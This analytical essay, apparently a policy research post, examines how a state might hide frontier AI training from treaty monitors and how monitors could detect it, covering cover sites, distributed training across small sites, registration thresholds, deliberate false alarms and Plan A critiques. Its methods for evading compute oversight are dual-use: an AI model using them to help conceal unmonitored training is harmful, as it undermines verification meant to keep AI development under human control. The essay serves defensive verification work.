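Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, offers a check on these figures. According to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the project planned to train a 535-billion-parameter model on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 racks for about three months, using 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Those racks hold 792 chips, worth about 2,000 H100e by Nvidia's specifications, so they would run at about 17% of peak speed, half the rate assumed in the table. Part of the reason may be that the model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes the chips exchange a lot of data.

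At 150 kilowatts a rack, the Marin run would draw about 1.65 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a 100-day run would need 5.5 megawatts for 10^25 operations and 55 megawatts for 10^26, slightly more than in the H100 row. A monitor should therefore be wary of assuming that newer chips cut the power needed, although a state with better engineers than Marin's might get closer to the lower rows. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the project's staff at ten. That team, with the power supply of a modest factory, was set to use nearly three times the lowest limit in the published treaty proposals, 10^24 operations.

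An owner could also use fewer chips for longer. The 3,300 H100s that perform 10^25 operations in 100 days would perform 10^26 in 1,000 days. But the owner would be committed to one model for nearly three years, and others might find much better methods in that time.

### How many ordinary sites are that size?

A smaller site can hide among far more sites of similar size. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and industry takes roughly two-thirds of it, an average of about 760 gigawatts. If we roughly assume that sites of around 5, 50 and 500 megawatts each account for a fifth of industry's use, China would have about 30,000 industrial sites of around 5 megawatts, 3,000 of around 50 and 300 of around 500. The last figure is at least plausible, since China's aluminium smelters alone use about 69 gigawatts, nearly half of what those 300 sites would draw.

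Lists of real sites support the same conclusion. The world's roughly 200 smelters average nearly 600 megawatts each. The 137 cryptocurrency mines counted by the American government average 75 megawatts, and other kinds of business also operate in that range. A list of 5-megawatt sites would include car-parts factories, food plants, large hospitals, university campuses and many small data centres, and few governments publish a list that is close to complete. A monitor could visit every smelter in the world within a few years but could not visit every 5-megawatt site in one large country.

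### What size would matter?

If dangerous models took 10^27 operations to train, a cheat would need hundreds of megawatts and could use only the covers in the previous sections. Recent disclosures suggest that much less is enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

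Some models may be larger. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10^26. Our 150-megawatt site, with about 130,000 H100e, could perform 10^26 operations in 25 days, 3 × 10^26 in about 11 weeks and 10^27 in a little over eight months. So if Nesov is right, a cheat could match one of 2026's best models with a smaller site.

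The final training run is only part of the computing needed to develop a model. A 10^26 run on H100s takes about 79 million chip-hours, which would cost around $160 million at an assumed $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and training, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, that half would have paid for about 30 such runs. Much of this money goes to experiments, failed runs and generating training data.

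A state that had to discover its own methods would therefore need far more computing than the table shows. If its experiments took four times as much computing as the final run, a 46-megawatt site would be busy for 500 days. But many experiments are small enough to run elsewhere, perhaps in a declared hall where they are labeled as other work. A state that copied published or stolen methods could skip most of the experiments.

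Running the finished model takes much less power than training it, unless the state wants to sell it to the public. Cankaya's traffic estimate implies that 72 H100s, drawing about 100 kilowatts, could generate roughly 108,000 tokens a second, enough for about 2,000 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Copies that had to read long documents would need more chips. A secret hacking or weapons project might need no more than that, in which case the power needed for training would determine the size of the site.

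### A limit that keeps falling

Most published treaty limits count the operations used in training, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available during 2026 are about as useful as tripling the computing. If the same gain came every year, the power needed to train a 10^26-class model would fall from 46 megawatts to about 15 after one year and 5 after two.

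A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher estimate. It argues that developers who follow the leaders cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixtyfold a year. A commenter objects that the estimate leans on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with a great deal of computing. The objection seems right, but a cheat would usually be a follower too. If the sixtyfold rate held for even one year, 46 megawatts would fall to less than one.

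Better chips matter less than better algorithms. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the power needed for the same amount of computing would fall by less than half in two years. An agreement that tracked new chips could also keep most of them from a cheat, but it would have no equivalent way to withhold new algorithms.

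The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make advances in training methods public, on the theory that monitors would already be watching every cluster big enough to use them. The commenter backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this theory, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, if they aren't already. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

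A state that cheats may not need to train a model from scratch. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Reinforcement learning seems to explain much of the gain. A state that already had a good model when an agreement began could improve it in the same way without repeating the initial training, which is the largest part of the work.

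Some companies have begun to ask for lower thresholds in national law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the California law it supported earlier. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers. A national law can work at that level because regulators can demand companies' records. A treaty with the same limit would also need monitors who could find an unreported 5-megawatt site.

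### Splitting the run between sites

Researchers have found ways to train one model at separate sites without the constant exchange of data that ordinary training needs. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps, then sends out only the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this cuts the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of H, but that copies trained apart are harder to combine well.

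A later method, SparseLoCo, also compresses what each site sends. It divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so the block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later rounds.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model with volunteers over the ordinary internet. Each volunteer had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, gives a maximum of 20 volunteers at once. The volunteers exchanged updates every 30 steps, and by the figures above, each update would have been about 2 gigabytes, which a good office connection can send in under a minute.

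The table compares the run with others that Lidin and colleagues tested. The operation counts follow the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
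| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched two models trained in the normal way, though it did worse than both on four of the seven tests. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. The comparison models are also old, as Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The result shows that training over the internet can produce a reasonably good model, but Covenant-72B used only a two-hundredth of the computing in a 10^26 run.

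Google has tested the idea on its own chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a version in which sites do not wait for each other. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, giving less weight to sites that have fallen behind, and sends back the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched one trained in a single data centre.

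This version tolerates failures well. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, conventional training did useful work only 40% of the time, while training split across 16 independent groups of chips did so 86% of the time. A monitor who shut down one site of a secret network might therefore slow the run without stopping it. But the researchers used only about a thousand physical chips and simulated the rest.

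The number of sites is probably the largest unknown. Twenty sites, each holding about 1,650 H100s and drawing 2.3 megawatts, could together perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Covenant-72B also had about twenty participants, though they were far smaller, as was the model. Scher and Thiergart's worry about sites of 5,000 chips looks well founded, because seven such sites could perform as many operations in the same time.

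Training across thousands of tiny sites would be harder because of the data they would have to exchange. Each of Covenant-72B's participants downloaded everyone else's updates, which came to nearly 40 gigabytes a round with 20 participants. With a trillion-parameter model and 2,000 participants, each would have to download about 55 terabytes a round. A central server could average the updates first, but each site sends only part of its update, and 2,000 sites would rarely choose the same parameters. The average would therefore include almost every parameter and take up perhaps a terabyte. Downloading it on a 1-gigabit line would take more than two hours, while the 30 training steps in each Covenant-72B round took about four and a half minutes. Better compression might solve this, but nobody has published a run on that scale.

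### A threshold of sixteen chips

A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second or if their owner used them on the same job.

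MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a loophole in this rule. An owner could spread thousands of chips over sites just below the limit and, if monitors found one, deny any connection to the rest. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, under which owners must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

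The memory limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale to China, has about 15% of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. An owner could have kept 107 H20s under the original limit, with about 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The new limit allows 13. Training usually takes around 12 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of about 100 billion parameters by itself. To train a larger model, the owner has to split each copy of it between several sites, which would then have to communicate constantly.

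MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from small published experiments, and in April the full report was still unpublished. Doubling the cost might not deter a government that could already afford a $3 billion cluster. The number of sites is the better obstacle, because MIRI expects that a cheat would need tens of thousands, and any of the technicians who set them up and maintain them could report the network.

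The lower limit also covers much ordinary equipment. One standard server with eight B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every Covenant-72B participant would have had to register. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 22 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, enough for up to 1.4 million clusters of 16, although most of the chips are in much larger sites. Universities and small companies would have to report machines that pose no danger alone, and inspectors would need a way to handle honest mistakes.

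### China's hidden bitcoin mines

China, which banned bitcoin mining in 2021, has the largest known example of people hiding a heavy electrical load by dividing it up. The University of Cambridge's mining map, which uses records from cooperating pools, showed China's share of the world's hashrate falling to zero that July and standing at 22% in September. Cambridge's researchers thought many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location over the summer with foreign internet addresses. Reuters reported in late 2025 that China's share was still around 14%.

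In September 2021 that share was about 30 exahashes a second. At 50 joules per terahash, a reasonable figure for machines of the time, the miners were using 1.5 gigawatts, more than 30 times what a 10^26 run would need on H100s. They kept mining in a country whose government wanted to stop them and controlled the grid companies. A few dozen megawatts spread over small sites could presumably go unnoticed too, especially by foreigners.

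But mining is much easier to divide than training. Each mining machine works alone and needs almost no data, so a miner can leave 50 of them running unattended beside a small hydroelectric dam. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, and China makes nearly all of them. An eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and foreign suppliers have records of most of its parts, so spreading the chips over many buildings doesn't reduce the number known to be missing.

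The miners were also hiding from their own government, and some local officials may have tolerated them for the income. A state with a secret cluster would have the police and the power company on its side, so the comparison understates how well it could hide a small site. Outsiders could also estimate the total of China's hidden mining because miners have to send their guesses to a pool to be paid, while a secret training run wouldn't have to send its results to anyone outside.

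### Which covers fit which size

The table gives a judgement of which covers would be plausible at each cluster size. The operation counts assume 100 days at 35% of peak speed, with H100s at the lower end and Google's newest chips at the upper end.

| Power for computing | Operations in 100 days | Covers that would fit | What the owner would still have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 kW at each of thousands of sites | 10^25 to 10^26 in total, if the method works at all | Offices, workshops, rented rooms | Steady uploads from places with nothing to send |
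| 1–10 MW | 2 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | Most factories, a working mine, a rented hall in a shared data centre | AI chips and their network, if an inspector came |
| 10–100 MW | 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 | A bitcoin mine, a cloud hall, a paper mill, a chip factory | Missing output, or the customers of the cloud hall |
| 100–500 MW | 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | A large bitcoin mine, a cloud campus, a hall beside a very large smelter | Missing output, and cooling that the claimed business might not need |
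| Over 500 MW | More than 10^27 | A declared cloud campus | Who is using it |

Below about 10 megawatts, the owner hardly needs a disguise, since nobody has a reason to ask what the site does. One such site would be too small to train a model as strong as the best of 2026 within a few months, but ten or twenty together might be enough if low-communication training works as well at that scale as it has in tests.

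The bands depend on the type of chip. A state with only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would get a third less computing from the same power than it would with H100s. Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 operations. To match that in 100 days, the state would need about 210 megawatts, which is too much for a paper mill to be a believable cover.

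## How should the signs be combined, and how often would they mislead?

Nearly every sign of a training cluster can also appear at an honest site, and a rich owner can hide most of them. A monitor therefore has to combine weak evidence. The calculation is simple, but when secret clusters are rare, most flagged sites can still be honest. Assuming the tests are independent also gives the wrong result when one disguise defeats several of them.

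### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 2,000 large sites and one of them hides a training cluster. A test flags 90% of hidden clusters and 5% of honest sites, so a flag is 18 times as likely at a hidden cluster as at an honest site (a likelihood ratio of 18). But the test would also flag about 100 of the 1,999 honest sites, so any particular flagged site would have less than a 1% chance of being the cluster.

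Now suppose the monitor has more tests with the same error rates, and that each fails for reasons unrelated to the others.

| Tests that all flag the site | Honest sites still on the list | Chance that the cluster is still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | About 5 | 81% | 14% |
| Three | 0.25 on average | 73% | 74% |

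The second test makes the search practical. At New START's limit of 18 inspections a year, visiting 100 sites would take over five years, while visiting five would take a few months. However, there is a 19% chance that the shorter list omits the real cluster. A monitor could instead visit every site that either test flagged, which would catch the cluster 99% of the time but add about 195 honest sites.

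A training rhythm in the power supply is a weaker sign, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 5. It would raise the chance that any one of these 2,000 sites is hiding training to only 0.25%, so a monitor should check other records before inspecting the site. Smaller clusters would be harder to find because the search would have to cover more sites. If it covered 30,000 sites of around 5 megawatts, two tests would leave 75 honest sites on the list.

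The example also assumes that a cluster exists. If the monitor thought there was only a 10% chance of one anywhere in the country, a site flagged by both tests would have a 1.6% chance of being the cluster, not 14%.

Nobody has measured these error rates for real tests. Measuring false alarms would be fairly easy, because a monitor could try a test on sites whose business is already known. About 450 such sites would be enough to estimate a 5% false alarm rate to within two percentage points. Measuring the catch rate is much harder, because there is no known disguised cluster to test. Bitcoin mines that have openly become AI data centres could stand in for one, or a friendly government could pay a team to disguise a real hall and see whether monitors detected it.

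### When one disguise defeats several tests

If two tests each miss 10% of disguised clusters, and their misses are independent, a cluster has a 1% chance of evading both. But if one owner in ten has the money and skill to beat the first test, and the same preparations beat the second, then 10% of clusters evade both. A third test of the same kind wouldn't help.

A cluster hidden at a working bitcoin mine or smelter could realistically pass most of the earlier tests at once, because the mine or smelter is a real business.

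False alarms also come in clusters. A sanctioned bitcoin miner, for example, could fail several tests because it has its own reasons for secrecy. If half of the 100 honest sites that failed the first test also failed the second, 50 would stay on the list instead of five. Among sites that failed the first test, the second test would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8, making it nearly useless.

A state could also create false alarms on purpose. Installing battery cabinets and spare coolers at a dozen real cryptocurrency mines would cost little compared with a $3 billion cluster, and checking those mines might use up most of a year's inspections.

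Monitors should therefore group signs by what it would take to defeat them. Power use, heat and outward appearance mostly belong together, because a well-designed site can make all three fit its cover story. Chip records fail for other reasons, such as forged paperwork or a secret factory, and disguising the site does not explain a gap in them. Insiders fail to expose a site when they are frightened, loyal or unaware of what it does. One missing shipment of servers and one former technician's account would together be stronger evidence than several more suspicious satellite images.

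Even chip records and insider reports are not fully independent. A government that makes its own chips and controls its police and press weakens both, and is also best placed to build a good cover.

### How many people would know?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the FBI checked each person's background, and calls people the leakiest part of any secure project. The project stayed out of the newspapers, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A treaty monitor looking for disguised AI training likewise needs only one insider to reveal it.

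A disguised cluster needs far fewer people. Even TeraWulf's Kentucky site, three times the size of ours, should need no more than about 1,000 builders and 95 permanent staff of its own. Most builders could believe the cover story, but the people who install the AI servers and repair their network would know it was false. Including engineers, buyers and officials, perhaps 300 people would know.

As another invented example, if each of them had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of telling a foreign government, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of them did so within a year. If fear of the police cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, that would fall to 3%.

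The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its verification tools, so that employees can credibly attest to their employers' claims. Inspectors can check a named technician's description of a room. An agreement could offer asylum, money and a secure way to make contact, though staff in a closed state might never hear of the offer.

A separate AI Frontiers proposal for "whole-lab inspection" would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to work logs, messages and code and the right to question staff. They would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. Most of this concerns declared companies, but it could help find hidden ones, since a secret project probably needs experienced researchers,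 and their former colleagues might notice that they had left without saying where they were going.

A reader objected that a classified site would be closed to inspectors. The reply was that refusing inspection is itself grounds for pressure or sabotage, as with uranium enrichment plants. But pressure or sabotage is possible only once somebody has found the site.

Interviews in a closed state have a poor record. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists refused to talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room. Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi defector whom American intelligence called Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted inventing it.

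Human sources may still become more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence easy to collect but bury it in noise and disinformation. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

### Would the warning come in time?

Once a run is finished, the model fits on a hard drive and nobody can reliably recall it, so a monitor has until the end of training to stop the run. A new site on Horinger's schedule would give the monitor about 700 days, counting 20 months of construction and a 100-day run. Converting an old building as quickly as xAI did at Colossus 1 would cut that to about 220 days. The table compares the main kinds of evidence with those times, and its last column is a judgement.

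| Evidence | When it could first appear | Likely delay | Chance of arriving before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of construction | When outdoor work begins | Days to weeks | Good for a new site, poor for an indoor conversion |
| Thermal images | When the machines start | Days, or weeks under cloud | Fair, if someone already suspects the site |
| Electricity records | When the machines start | A month or more | Fair, if the state shares honest records |
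| Chip records | When the chips go missing | One or two years in recent smuggling cases | Poor, unless the owner gathered chips slowly |
| Insiders | At any stage | Unpredictable | Depends on the country |

An inspection then has to follow. The Chemical Weapons Convention schedules challenge inspections within days, but its members have been unwilling to request one since it took effect in 1997.

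Very large projects take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, and notes that power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, though government backing might shorten this. But our 150-megawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in 25 days, before a monthly electricity bill arrived.

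A slow monitor has a much better chance against a state that needs to keep its cluster secret for years. A monitor with a 5% chance of finding the site each month would find it during a 100-day run only 16% of the time, but would almost certainly find it within ten years. At 1% a month, the figures would be 3% and 70%. These calculations overstate the long-run chances, because a cover that has worked for a year is probably a good one.

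Nuclear inspectors also base their timetable on how quickly a violator could act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, roughly the time a state would need to turn it into a weapon. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers how each of the agency's tools might be used in an AI agreement. The timetable is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how long a secret cluster would take to produce something dangerous.

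### Plan A's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to answer that question is Plan A, published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and delay its development until 2040.

The two governments would jointly control new chip production, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips are in data centres too big to hide and that the rest should be traceable through the records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. He expects 98.5% of chips to be accounted for. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's writers, estimates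 that about 99% of AI computing is in large sites that states could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him.

The plan's supplement on covert AI projects considers a well-run Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, against a competent American effort to stop it. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% range) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The optimistic end of that range is 0.1%, and Alexander's figure of 1.5% for untracked chips is slightly beyond the pessimistic end.

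The supplement's median estimate is that China could divert about 1.5 million H100e of chips before anyone looks for the finished project. That would equal Colossus 2, or about eleven sites like ours. The supplement expresses great confidence that no such project remains by 2040 in the story, because lie detectors and better ways of checking computing exist by then. It concludes that a monitor would very likely find a project of that size even without those tools, but with less confidence. It also examines a secret project under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail.

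Past smuggling is a reason for caution about the low end. The chips that Epoch AI thinks reached China illegally by the end of 2025 were about 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is loose because enforcement was much weaker than Plan A assumes and most of those chips went to ordinary buyers who had no need to hide them from their own government.

*Plan A* relies less on catching a covert project than on the project being slow. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a best guess that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would be six times slower with a tenth of the computing, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same slowdown applied to a second tenfold cut, a hundredth of the computing would make it 36 times slower, with a range of roughly 12 to 64. Alexander reports that the untracked 1.5% would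 need more than a decade. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving. Larsen also says that his colleagues had differing intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about them.

### What the critics say

Software is Plan A's weakest point, because a discovery can spread to a secret site when chips cannot. Plan A would also make AI research public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, argues that a published breakthrough in how models learn on the job would be a huge gift to any covert project. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement argue that researchers may even find an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case tracking 98.5% of chips would not be enough. The AI Futures Project's answer is to restrict new algorithms and let declared AI improve mainly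 through more computing, which a secret project can't copy.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the system would work without trust, arguing that each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that, by the project's own account, many essential systems do not exist yet.

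Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, concerns the declared chips. Plan A lets the world build a huge stock of these chips but bars their use for the most dangerous research, so a state that broke the agreement could switch them to that research. To deter this, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running. Davidson's first objection is that this deterrent requires quick and reliable detection.

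Declared chips may be a larger gap than hidden ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audits of how AI companies divide their computing between research and other work. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% when companies try to cheat. If the same error applied to all declared computing, it would be at least four times the share that Plan A expects a state to hide.

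### How much certainty is enough?

Arms-control negotiators have long argued that a treaty does not need perfect verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, defended a missile treaty by the standard of "effective" verification, which required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. A few hidden missiles would not have been militarily significant, since both sides had thousands.

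Insisting on stricter verification can leave both sides worse off. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, and both kept testing underground for decades. Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about verification and still find workable ways to check some AI agreements. Without an agreement, no state has to declare any of its chips.

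The opposing case is that any amount of cheating on AI may be harmful. An extra missile adds one warhead, but an AI that can do AI research might help build a better AI, which helps build the next. By one common and very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same as one H100. With algorithms as efficient as the brain, which nobody has, 1.5 million hidden H100e could run more than a million human-level researchers. The incentive to cheat also grows when rivals obey the rules, because they stop advancing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as being over factories, computing and talent.

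Which side is right depends partly on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. One of Plan A's authors argued in the discussion that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs, about the size of our site, would gain little under Plan A because the declared projects would have far better AI. Under a complete halt, he argued, the same project might win by improving its algorithms for ten years while nobody else made progress. A critic who preferred a halt, enforced by destroying the chip factories, replied that hidden chips wear out after about five years and that spies would be more than 70% likely to find the project. Neither has much evidence for these numbers. But an agreement that keeps lawful AI ahead of anything a small site could build can tolerate more hidden chips than a total ban can.

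Harsher responses should also require more certainty. In the invented example, a 14% chance that a site hides a cluster is ample reason to ask for an inspection, since a mistake would waste a few days' work. Suppose 90% of cheats would refuse and 20% of honest owners would too, to protect military or trade secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance to about 42%. That might justify sanctions, but a government that destroyed its rival's data centres on that evidence would be wrong more often than right. The parties would have to agree beforehand which response each level of evidence permits. Even with full legal power over the Cheyenne bitcoin mine, the American government took 21 months to go from a warning to an order.
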